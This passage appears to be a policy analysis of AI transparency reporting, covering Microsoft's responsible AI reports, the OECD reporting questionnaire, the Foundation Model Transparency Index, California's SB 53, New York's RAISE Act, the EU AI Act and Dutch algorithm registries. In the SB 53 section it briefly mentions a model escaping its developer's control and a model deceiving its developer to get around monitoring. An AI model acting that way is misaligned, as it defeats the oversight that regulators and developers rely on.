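Microsoft doesn't report how many releases the reviewers refused, delayed or changed. It could have published the same sentence whether they had refused 100 of the 450 sensitive uses or none. It does mention that uses in a restricted category cannot go ahead, and that the team behind one customer-service agent halts deployment if the agent fails quality tests, but not how often a use has been blocked or a deployment halted.

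A more useful version, with invented numbers, might read: "Of 450 reviews completed, reviewers approved 210 products as submitted, approved 200 after changes, and refused 15. Teams withdrew the other 25. Reviews delayed 60 launches by more than a month." These figures would not name a product or reveal a customer's secrets.

A low refusal rate could be a good sign. Microsoft tries to involve its reviewers early in development, and if this works, teams will fix or drop bad ideas before anyone has to refuse them. The number of products changed after review is probably more informative, provided the company gives examples, since rewording a help page and removing a dangerous feature would both count as changes. It would also help to know how many reviewers there are. If ten people share 450 cases a year, each reviews about one a week and has time for serious work, whereas three people would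 each have to review about three a week.

### When the rules change during the year

Review counts also depend on a company's rules for what needs a review. Microsoft sets these in its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook that dates from 2019. The company rewrote it for the 2026 report, with input from more than 80 employees across over 30 teams and an analysis of more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

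The new Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers the AI that Microsoft makes, with separate requirements for models, platforms on which customers build, and finished applications. Core requirements apply to everything in each category, and additional ones apply to particular situations, such as frontier models, agents, or chatbots that people may become emotionally attached to. For these chatbots, a new Sensitive Interactions Policy requires teams to use techniques that prevent the chatbot from behaving like a person, with stronger protections for young users.

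The new Deployer Chapter applies when Microsoft uses another company's AI application, either internally or on its own websites. A team has to read the developer's documentation, check whether the use is restricted or sensitive, assess the risks, and record the remaining risks and its reasons for going ahead. This fills a gap, because a company can cause harm just as easily with AI it didn't build. However, the four case studies in this part of the report are all about Microsoft's own products, which the chapter doesn't yet cover. Microsoft acknowledges this, but readers get no example of the new rules in use.

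The rewrite makes future comparisons harder. Third-party applications now fall under the Standard, which could increase the number of reviews. Microsoft has also changed how it sorts products by risk. Employees now answer a few factual questions, and a tool assigns the requirements. Microsoft wrote that this helps "right-size requirements", which could mean low-risk products now face fewer of them. If next year's count falls, it may be because Microsoft built fewer risky products or because fewer products met the threshold.

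Microsoft released the 2022 version of the Standard publicly. The 2026 report describes the new version but doesn't reproduce it or link to it in the endnotes. A short list of the requirements that Microsoft added, removed or relaxed would let readers judge whether the rules had become stricter. Microsoft could also count one quarter's reviews under both the old and new rules.

### Describing failures

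A company has to decide what counts as an incident before it can report any. Microsoft's 2025 report gave no total, but it claimed that every "incident-level" event in 2024 involved someone deliberately trying to misuse a product or get around its safeguards, and that none came from a malfunction or ordinary use. Chatbots often give ordinary users false answers, so the threshold for an incident must have excluded a great deal. The report doesn't state the threshold, which makes the claim hard to assess.

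The 2026 report is better on this point because it has numbers. In 2025, the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates reports of flaws, received more than 11,000 submissions, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft broke the cases down by type:

| Type of case | Share |
|---|---|
| Not a vulnerability | 28.0% |
| Disclosure of information | 21.3% |
| Harm derived from AI | 13.0% |
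| Spoofing | 7.8% |
| Not a safety harm | 7.4% |
| Gaining privileges that the user should not have | 5.6% |
| Running code remotely | 5.0% |
| Investigators could not reproduce the problem | 4.5% |
| All other types | 7.4% |

About 40% of the cases either involved no vulnerability or safety harm or could not be reproduced. If the shares refer to the 600 cases, as the text implies, roughly 130 involved information disclosure and 80 involved harm derived from AI. Microsoft warns in an endnote that the data are noisy and show only general trends. It is also unclear whether all 11,000 submissions were about AI. More importantly, these are mostly reports of flaws, so they don't show how many people an AI product harmed, and the figures would rise if a company encouraged more researchers to look for flaws.

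A good account of a single failure covers what happened, when, how many people it affected, what the company did, and whom it told. Microsoft, for example, describes how outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the log customers use to see who opened what. Microsoft had a second set of records, so its investigators searched more than 90 million log entries. They found no evidence that anyone had exploited the fault or that customers had been harmed, and Microsoft fixed it. The account is useful and quite candid, but it leaves out when the fault began, how long it lasted, how many customers it might have affected, and whether Microsoft told them.

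Case studies can explain decisions that numbers can't. The most informative one in 2026, about MAI-Image-1, shows a specific risk, the decision it led to, and the drawback of that decision. The team first tested the model without filters, then added filters and tested it again on the team's own set of hostile prompts and on a public benchmark. In a final check on child safety, the team noticed that the model might draw children when nobody had asked for them, for example in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter stricter, knowing that this would block some harmless images.

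The study of Copilot Health is weaker. The team worried that people would leave out important details, such as a recent long-haul flight when asking about calf pain, so it designed the product to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians helped evaluate the product, but the report doesn't give their findings or say how often Copilot Health asked the right question.

Every product in the case studies of Microsoft's 2025 and 2026 reports eventually reached users, so the case studies can't show what happens when a review goes badly. Microsoft could commit in advance to describing the review that took longest and one product it refused to release, anonymized if necessary.

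### Having the report checked

Small inconsistencies suggest that a report needs a closer check. Microsoft puts the number of engineers, policymakers and customers it trained at "nearly 20,000" on its website and "more than 20,000" in its report. The difference is trivial, but an outside checker would have asked for the actual number.

Accountants call this kind of check assurance, which has two main levels. For limited assurance, the assurer asks questions, does some testing, and states whether anything suggested that the figures were wrong. Reasonable assurance takes more testing and ends with a positive opinion that the figures are right, as in an audit of financial accounts. To check the 450 sensitive-use reviews, an assurer could sample the case files, confirm that each review took place within the period, and look for duplicates. Checking that the incident figures are complete is harder,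 because the assurer has to search support tickets, legal claims and news reports for incidents that the company never logged.

The 2026 report has no assurance statement, although Microsoft has had the accounting firm Deloitte review selected figures in its environmental reporting.

Readers may mistake other outside checks for assurance of the report. In 2025, Microsoft announced that Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat version had been certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. By 2026, nine products were certified, including GitHub Copilot and Copilot Health. For this certificate, an auditor checks whether the company has a sound system for managing AI risks and follows it. This is real outside scrutiny, but the auditor doesn't confirm the numbers in the annual report or certify that a product is safe.

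Microsoft worked with ten firms on general red-teaming of its products, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological and chemical weapons. These outside testers can find faults in a model, but they have no role in deciding whether Microsoft describes those faults fairly in its report.

### Publishing

Delay makes a report less useful, especially when the products change every few months. The 2026 report came out quickly, a little over two months after its review period ended, but its red-team and incident figures were already more than eight months old.

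Most people will read only the summary, so what it includes matters. Under "What we have accomplished at scale", Microsoft lists the people it trained, the laws it analysed, the employees it consulted, the clinicians who assessed Copilot Health, and its work on testing AI in more languages. These are all process measures. The 600 safety and security cases don't appear on that page or in Microsoft's launch post, which concentrates on the new Standard, tools and partnerships. Someone who reads only the summary will learn that the programme is large and busy, but not what went wrong.

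With little extra work, a company can also publish the figures as a spreadsheet, with the definition and dates of each one, and list any it has corrected or dropped since the previous year. It should keep old reports online, because most of the comparisons above are impossible without them.

### What Google and Amazon publish

Google promised only "regular" reports, but it has reported on its AI principles every year since 2019, giving it a longer record than Microsoft. The same questions apply to Google's reports: whether each figure has dates, whether the measures stay the same, and whether any of them could make the company look bad.

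Google's case also shows why readers should compare a company's rules, as well as its reports, from year to year. On 4 February 2025, the day it published its progress report for 2024, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. This was arguably a bigger change than any that a count of reviews or research papers could show.

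Amazon has no annual report of this kind. Its main substitute is the AI Service Cards it introduced in late 2022. Each card covers a service's uses and limits, the choices Amazon made in designing it, and advice on getting good results. For a customer deciding whether to use a face-matching service, a card is more practical than a report on the whole company. Microsoft's new application and platform cards serve the same purpose.

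But even a complete set of cards wouldn't amount to an annual report. The cards cover only services that Amazon offers, not those it decided against releasing. They also give no company-wide totals for incidents, reviews or customers turned away. The closest Amazon has come to a company-wide account is the report it filed in 2025 under the OECD's template. In its shareholder proposal, IPJC asks for more than the cards or that report provide, because a list of sales that didn't match Amazon's principles would be an outcome measure.

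### Whether these reports are worth having

The best argument for annual reports is that they let outsiders later compare what a company did with what it said it would do. In 2024, Microsoft wrote that it was building capacity for outside experts to test highly capable models before release, and two years later it could say how many firms and institutes were involved. In 2025, it said it would publish more about the content used to train its general-purpose models, and that its product documents would separate its own responsibilities from its customers'. By 2026, it had published summaries of training data for several models and 20 new cards that set out those responsibilities.

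The record is useful only while the company keeps reporting on the same things. Microsoft stopped publishing its staff total after one report and its statement on red-team coverage after another. Readers can't tell whether it dropped them because they had become embarrassing or simply because it redesigned the report.

Reports may also improve discipline inside a company, because it has to collect figures before it can publish them. In September 2024 Microsoft launched an internal dashboard that tracks whether teams have completed the requirements of its Responsible AI Standard. There is no evidence that the annual report prompted this, and new laws such as the EU's AI Act gave the company good reason to do it anyway. Microsoft probably now has the data for an excellent measure, the share of products that met every requirement before release, but it hasn't published that figure.

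The main objection to these reports is that the company writes its own and can leave out whatever it likes. Fixing a short list of measures for several years in advance, including at least a few outcomes, would remove some of that choice. Refusals, delays and serious incidents would suit such a list because they will mean much the same in 2029 as they do now. Companies may object that AI changes too quickly for a fixed list, and this is true of some measures, such as reviews of agents, which few people would have thought to count in 2023.

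A second objection is that without outside assurance, readers have to take the figures on trust. Invented figures are probably rare, partly because the FTC could treat them as deceptive. Omission is the more serious problem, and ordinary assurance doesn't solve it. An assurer who confirms that Microsoft held 450 reviews has no duty to ask how many ended in a refusal, unless the company includes that question in the assurer's contract.

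## Reporting under a shared template or a law

A company can leave less out of a report when someone else sets the questions, and less still when a regulator can fine it for a missing or false answer. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a voluntary questionnaire that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have all answered. California and the European Union already require some reports by law, and New York will start in January 2027.

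### The OECD questionnaire

The questionnaire grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. They agreed on a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, and later asked the OECD for a way to monitor who was following it. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the first version of the questionnaire opened in February 2025 and received 25 reports. It covered how a company finds and manages risks, secures its systems, reports to the public, assigns responsibility and marks AI-generated content, and what research and public benefits it supports.

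Most of the questions were open-ended, so companies could choose how much to write. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’*, partly attributed the wide variance in the answers to this lack of structure. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, give the length of Amazon's report as 23 pages and that of ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, as 10.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, which companies began using in 2026, replaces much of the free text with tick boxes. This makes the answers easier to count, but a tick can give readers very little information. One question asks what a company's public documents contain "for any of your AI products", so a company with 50 products could tick the box for red-team results after publishing them for one. The form also asks for links, which readers can use to check how many products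 a tick covers, though this may take time.

The new form also fits cloud providers badly. It lets a respondent identify as a model developer, an application developer or a deployer, but a company that hosts other companies' models has to tick "Other". In the security questions, a respondent can say that its contracts pass security responsibilities to "model or infrastructure providers". An AWS customer could therefore point to AWS, but the form has no question where AWS would list the responsibilities it has accepted.

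By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published another 35 reports. Microsoft filed for a second time that October, and Google appears to have done so too, while Amazon's only report dates from October 2025. Smaller organizations have also filed, including a preparatory school in Korea, which has done so twice. Meta, xAI and Nvidia have never filed.

The OECD says that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the companies' answers before publication. A review for Brookings, a think tank in Washington, recommended stronger verification and more clarity about who the reports are for. IT Brief Australia reports that Microsoft contributed to the task force that developed version 2.0 of the form. This probably made the form more practical, but it also means that companies have some influence over the questions they answer.

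### One question, three answers

The 2025 version included a question for every company on whether it published clear reports about what its advanced AI can do, where it fails and how people should use it. Three further parts of the question dealt with how often the company updates these reports, how they cover new releases, and which kinds of test results they include.

| | Microsoft, April 2025 | Google, April 2025 | Amazon, October 2025 |
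|---|---|---|---|
| Documents it names | Phi-4 model card and technical report, 40 Transparency Notes, annual report | Annual progress report, model cards, Gemini 1.5 technical report | Service Cards, technical reports, Nova Premier evaluation report |
| How often it updates them | With new models and significant changes; the annual report yearly | Progress report yearly; model cards and technical reports "regularly" | No answer here, but "with each new release" in a later answer |
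| Test results in the answer | None | None | None |

Microsoft was the most specific about its documents. It cited one that anyone can check, the Transparency Note for the Azure OpenAI Service, which it updated in May 2024 to cover GPT-4o. Amazon was the most specific about testing. It named the three dangers covered in its Nova Premier report (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research) and elsewhere named two of the outside evaluators, Nemesys Insights and METR. Google was the only one to go through the three parts in order, but for test results it referred readers to its technical reports and model cards.

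Google wrote "regularly" in its filing, and an examiner would have asked how long after a release that allows. Nine days before Google filed, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its top model, without a model card. The card Google eventually published was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a fuller technical report would follow.

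One advantage of open questions over tick boxes is that companies sometimes volunteer useful figures. Microsoft's 2025 filing gives two totals that its annual report for the same year left out. Employees submitted 396 sensitive-use cases in 2024, and the company's responsible AI community had grown to more than 540 people, over half of them working on it full-time. If a submitted case and a review are the same thing, the roughly 450 reviews in the year to June 2026 suggest growth of about 14% from the 2024 figure.

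### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Unlike the OECD, researchers at Stanford and other universities score what companies disclose. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. The indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing), the model itself (such as its abilities and risks), and what happens after release. For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information. From the second, they asked companies to submit information, which led some to disclose things they had never published before.

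Google's entry for December 2025 shows how strict the scoring can be. The first indicator covers how a company acquired its training data. Google answered that it used "most of these industry methods" and listed kinds of data, including web pages, code, images and audio. The Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* scores this answer zero because Google did not state which methods it used, whereas the OECD would have published the same answer without comment.

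| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Microsoft | Not scored | 62 | Not scored |
| Average of all companies | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |

The index's average score fell by 17 points between the last two editions, but much of the fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Five companies left, including Microsoft, and they had averaged 63 in 2024. The four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by 6 points, from 55 to 49.

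Even that smaller drop is hard to interpret, because the researchers also changed the indicators, adding new ones on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. Amazon's fall from 41 to 39 could easily reflect harder indicators. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 and IBM's rise from 64 to 95 are too large to dismiss this way. The index would be more useful if the researchers also published each year's scores on the unchanged indicators.

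A high score on the index means that a company is open, not that its models are safe. But the index shows that a company can answer far more questions than most do. IBM, which came first by a wide margin, hasn't filed a report with the OECD.

### Who California's law covers

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers.

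*SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are all far above that level, so whether the law covers them depends on how much computing they used in training.

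The definition doesn't cover companies that only host a model. When OpenAI offers a model through Azure, OpenAI has to publish the report, not Microsoft. Microsoft would have to publish one for a model of its own above the threshold. A cloud provider that adapts someone else's frontier model for its customers also seems to fall outside the law, because the developer must itself have used, or intend to use, computing power above the threshold.

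Outsiders may struggle to tell which models the law covers, because the required disclosures don't include the amount of computing used in training. The legislature seems to have seen this problem, since it told California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether people outside a company can verify them.

### What California makes them publish

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model with no meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The framework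 has to cover ten topics, including security for model weights and the use of outside evaluators. The company has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and justify the change.

A developer must also publish a report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must include basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can put all this in a model card instead of a separate document.

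Google would probably have broken this rule with Gemini 2.5 Pro if the law had been in force and the model had met the threshold. The law exempts access given mainly for "developing or evaluating" a model, but a company would find it hard to claim that exemption for an early version that ordinary customers could use.

The law has separate rules for risks that arise before release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The public doesn't see these summaries.

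Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a rival government could steal a frontier model without triggering a report under that heading. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Very few of the 600 safety and security cases in Microsoft's last annual report would probably qualify.

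These incident reports are also exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed, so Californians will learn roughly how many incidents occurred but won't be able to compare companies such as Google and Amazon.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement or breaks its own framework. For the smallest company in this category, each fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report violations. This protection may matter more than the fines, because outsiders have few other ways to discover that a company has ignored its framework.

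### New York and the European Union

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators rewrite it. She said in her memorandum that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's law, with the same revenue threshold and a similar division between large developers and others.

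New York's RAISE Act differs in that developers will have 72 hours, not 15 days, to report a safety incident. Large developers must also disclose who owns them, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

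The EU's AI Act covers many more models than California's law. Every provider of a general-purpose model on the European market has to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties on testing, security and serious incidents. The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

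In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed it. A company can comply with the Act in another way, but it has to show the Commission that its way works. Under the code's chapter on safety, a signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each systemic-risk model, including its test results. The signatory has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The European public may therefore learn less about a model than California's public does, even though European officials can learn more.

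| Law | In force in December 2026? | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Attorney General and the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Yes, since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |

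The EU's maximum fine for a company with revenue of $300 billion would be $9 billion, so if legal duties change how these three companies report, the EU's are the most likely to do so. The answers to the OECD support this, since Hersey found that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

### Attempts to override the state laws

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so an agency has to persuade a court that the law is invalid, or Congress has to pass a law that overrides it.

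Members of Congress produced at least two drafts in 2026 that would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House proposal from June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. One safety group complained that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stricter bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), that bill would also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

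Neither draft had become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, but thinks a federal standard could follow. California has prepared for one in SB 53, which lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules instead of its own, as long as the federal rules are at least about as strict.

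### One test result under three sets of rules

Suppose a large developer runs 200 tests of whether its new frontier model will help someone make a biological weapon, and the model gives useful help in 12 of them. What the public learns about these results depends on which rules apply.

| | Microsoft's voluntary annual report | OECD questionnaire, version 2.0 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company discloses | Once a year | When it chooses to file | By the day it releases the model |
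| What it has to disclose | Nothing about any particular test | Whether it publishes test summaries for any product, with links | A summary of the assessment, its results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Does it have to state "12 out of 200"? | No | No | No |
| Does this extend to tests for bias or medical errors? | Only if the company chooses | Yes, under similar tick boxes | No |
| Who checks the answer? | Nobody, unless the company hires someone | Nobody | The Attorney General can investigate and sue |

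Under SB 53, the company might write that the model "provided limited assistance in a small number of tests, below our threshold for concern". That may well be enough to comply, because companies set their own risk thresholds and the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for disclosures, according to an official analysis for the California Assembly. But the company could not legally write that the model had given no help, because that would be a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

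SB 53 makes a company disclose something about severe risks while the information is still useful, and it penalizes lying. It does little to make two companies' results comparable, because someone would first have to specify the test and require companies to report a numerical result.

### Whether reporting should be compulsory

California's legislators justified SB 53 by finding that the main developers had already made it normal to publish safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported in a way that was "consistent and sufficient". Voluntary reporting can also make companies that disclose more look worse. Microsoft published a count of its AI safety and security cases while Amazon published no company-wide total, so a careless reader might conclude that Microsoft's products are more dangerous. Requiring every company to report removes this disadvantage. SB 53 does so for test summaries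 but not for incidents, because the public won't see which company had them.

Industry groups objected to both the cost and the content of SB 53. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called it "overly prescriptive and burdensome" and "untethered to measurable standards" in a statement published by the Kiowa County Press. He has a point about the standards, but adding measurable ones would make the law more prescriptive. A rule requiring every company to run the same test and publish its score would be easier to measure but would leave companies less choice.

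The cost of compliance is uncertain. It should be modest for companies that already publish model cards and safety frameworks, since they can reuse them. It could be greater for a developer just above the revenue threshold that has to satisfy California, New York and the EU at once, though New York's decision to copy much of California's law should save companies some duplicate work. The OECD's new form has an optional question on the staff time and money that companies spend on compliance, and the answers could provide badly needed evidence.

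The objection that reporting would expose trade secrets is weaker against SB 53, because the law lets developers redact them, along with details that would endanger security. Developers must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is better than voluntary reporting, which lets companies omit information without saying so, although someone still has to challenge excessive redactions.

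Defensive drafting is a more serious problem. Lawyers already prefer vague promises because specific ones carry legal risk, and that risk grows once a state can fine a company for breaking its own framework. Microsoft told the OECD that it would "pause development and deployment" if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. A lawyer worried about SB 53 might prefer "take appropriate measures", which is almost impossible to break. The law requires a company to justify a material change like this in public, so outsiders would at least have a chance to notice. But a company writing its first framework could use the vague wording from the start.

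A legislature could reduce this problem by writing minimum requirements into the law, such as a set of tests or a duty not to release a model above a stated level of risk. Such a law would regulate companies' conduct as well as their reporting, and it would need more support than a reporting law. Hochul's insistence on narrowing the RAISE Act suggests that this support may be hard to find.

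## How to build a registry of the AI systems that public bodies use

A registry of the AI that public bodies use has a standard entry for each system, so people can find out whether their own city uses AI to decide whose benefits to check. They can't learn this from a company's report. Several governments now publish such registries, and some also include simpler algorithms. Microsoft modeled its 2023 registry commitment on Amsterdam's registry.

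### Amsterdam's register and the city standard

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first city registers in September 2020. Amsterdam's began with a handful of algorithms, according to VentureBeat's *Amsterdam and Helsinki launch algorithm registries to bring transparency*. Entries covered the training data, what the city used the system for, and how staff used its predictions. The City of Amsterdam (2021) also invited readers of its description of the register to give feedback. The city's stated aim was to give residents "understandable and current information" about algorithms that affect them, as quoted in the Public Buyers Community's *Standard launched help cities open about algorithms*.

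Eurocities, a network of European cities, then turned the two registers into a shared template, the Algorithmic Transparency Standard. It launched in January 2023 after work by nine cities, including Barcelona, Brussels and Rotterdam (Wray, 2023). The template has fields for a system's purpose, type, geographical area and risk, according to I amsterdam's *Amsterdam helps set the standard for ethical use of AI*. Ajuntament de Barcelona's *A transparent and ethical municipal register for algorithms to improve public services* (2023) also lists training data, the legal framework and human supervision. Eurocities' *Algorithm transparency standard* (2023) describes a record that runs from a system's development until the city dismantles it. Keeping old entries is useful because a resident may dispute a decision years after the city has stopped using the system that contributed to it.

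Microsoft called this "an effective European model" when the standard was six months old and there was little evidence that it was effective. Eurocities itself said that most cities were using only simple algorithms.

The Dutch government launched a national register in December 2022. NL Digital Government, a government website, credits Amsterdam's example and links the register to the childcare benefits scandal. In that scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because of automated risk scores. By June 2026 Amsterdam had 69 entries in the national register, more than any other municipality.

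### What one entry tells a resident

The Dutch health inspectorate uses an algorithm to decide which new care providers to look at first. The national Algorithm Register includes a summary of the algorithm.

| Field | What the inspectorate entered | What a care provider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | New providers fill in a form, which goes into a system called NiZo, where an algorithm helps prioritise them | Learn that a request from the inspectorate may follow from this ranking |
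| Method | A decision tree based on business rules | Ask which rules applied, since staff can trace a decision tree step by step |
| Publication category | Impactful algorithm | Argue that the category is wrong |
| Impact assessment | A data protection impact assessment | Ask to see it |
| Status | In use | Confirm that the algorithm still affects new providers |
| Last change | 16 April 2026 | Ask whether the change altered the rules or only the text |
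| Publication standard | Version 1.0 | Check which template the inspectorate followed |

Suppose the owner of a new home-care company gets a request from the inspectorate soon after registering. If the algorithm is listed in the registry, the owner can ask whether it ranked the company highly and which answers on the form were responsible, and can correct any that were wrong. Otherwise, the owner might assume that every new company gets such a request.

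The ranking itself would be harder to contest. Choosing whom to inspect may not count as a decision that the owner can appeal, and a good challenge would need figures on how often highly ranked providers turn out to have problems. The entry is even less useful to a patient, because it covers the algorithm and not any particular company's ranking.

### Which systems should count

A government first has to decide whether to list only AI or any algorithm that affects people. An AI-only registry is shorter and easier to fill, but it might leave out the inspectorate's decision tree, and a provider ranked by handwritten rules has as much reason to know about the ranking as one ranked by machine learning. The Dutch data protection authority prefers the broader scope. In *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*, republished by PrivacyWeb, it argues that many algorithms with a large impact are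 not high-risk AI, so public bodies will still need registers alongside the EU's database of high-risk systems.

A broad scope can make the important entries harder to find. On 5 June 2026, the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 41 high-risk AI systems, 653 "impactful" algorithms and 757 others, so more than half of the entries were in the least serious category. Readers can filter by category, so the problem is tolerable as long as each entry is in the right one.

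Risk ratings in a registry may not be accurate, because the public bodies that use the systems also classify them. The Netherlands Court of Audit concluded in *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) that organisations have an incentive to rate their systems as low-risk, since a high rating brings more legal duties. A registry could require a one-sentence reason for each low rating, and an auditor could check a sample. It would also help to define the top risk category by a list of decisions, such as granting a benefit or selecting someone for a fraud investigation, instead of asking officials to judge how serious the effects are.

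Deciding which trials to register is harder. Of the 433 AI systems that the Court of Audit counted, 167 were experimental. Listing every trial would discourage staff from trying things, and many trials never affect anyone. A reasonable rule is to require an entry once a trial uses real people's cases and can influence what happens to those people.

### A model or a use, and who files

A city might use one language model both to summarise council minutes and to draft replies to benefit appeals. A single entry for the model would hide the difference between these uses, so an entry for each use serves residents better. Listing models instead would require fewer entries, and officials could quickly see who is affected if researchers find a fault in a model. A registry can provide most of the benefits of both approaches by listing uses and requiring each entry to name the supplier, model and version.

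This choice also affects the number of entries. The Dutch tax authority had dealt with 39 algorithms by mid-2025 but grouped some of them, which left 35 entries, according to a finance ministry letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. But 50 towns that buy the same parking software could file 50 entries for it. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how much AI a government uses.

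A public body knows what its AI system is for and who reviews the output, while the supplier knows how the system was trained and tested. If the public body alone files the registry entry, the technical fields may stay empty. An entry filed only by the supplier will describe the product but say little about how a particular town uses it. The best arrangement is probably for the public body to file the entry and be responsible for it, and for the purchasing contract to require the supplier to complete the technical fields. For cloud providers, this would be a modest extension of the product documents they already publish.

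Small bodies need the most help with filling in a register. On the Dutch register's dashboard, nearly 150 of the 342 municipalities had no entries in June 2026, and only 2 of the 25 regional health services had any. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection authority, has also found that smaller organisations lag behind, and it asked the new cabinet to invest in the register. Some bodies without entries may use no relevant algorithms, but the dashboard doesn't distinguish them from bodies that haven't looked. A body with nothing to report should therefore have to file a statement that it checked.

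### Fields, and what to leave out

Agencies leave fields blank when a template is long. ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a study of the Dutch register's users commissioned by the interior ministry, reports that their most common complaint was about empty and badly completed fields. Some users knew that an agency had done a data protection assessment that its entry omitted, which made them doubt the rest. But a short template that every agency completes may leave out information a resident needs in order to object.

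The users suggested a sensible compromise: make a few more fields compulsory, such as a contact person, and require a reason for any blank, for example "not done", "not relevant" or "we are working on this". A good compulsory core would be:

1. the decision or service that the system affects, and the body responsible for it;
2. what the system produces, such as a score or a draft letter, and what staff do with it;
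3. the kinds of personal data it uses, with sensitive ones such as nationality named;
4. the supplier, model and version;
5. how the body tested it, and the error rates it found, including for different groups of people;
6. the legal basis, and any impact assessment, with a link;
7. how to ask for an explanation or object, and whom to contact.

Public bodies are more likely to resist the fifth item than any other, but it would be the most useful to an outsider. Naming an impact assessment is a weak substitute. Dutch ministers told parliament in July 2026 that a study of human rights assessments of algorithms had found their depth varied greatly (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering*, 2026). The government encourages agencies to publish these assessments through the register but doesn't require it. Van Marum, then the responsible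 state secretary, promised parliament a decision by the end of 2026 on whether to make the assessments more binding.

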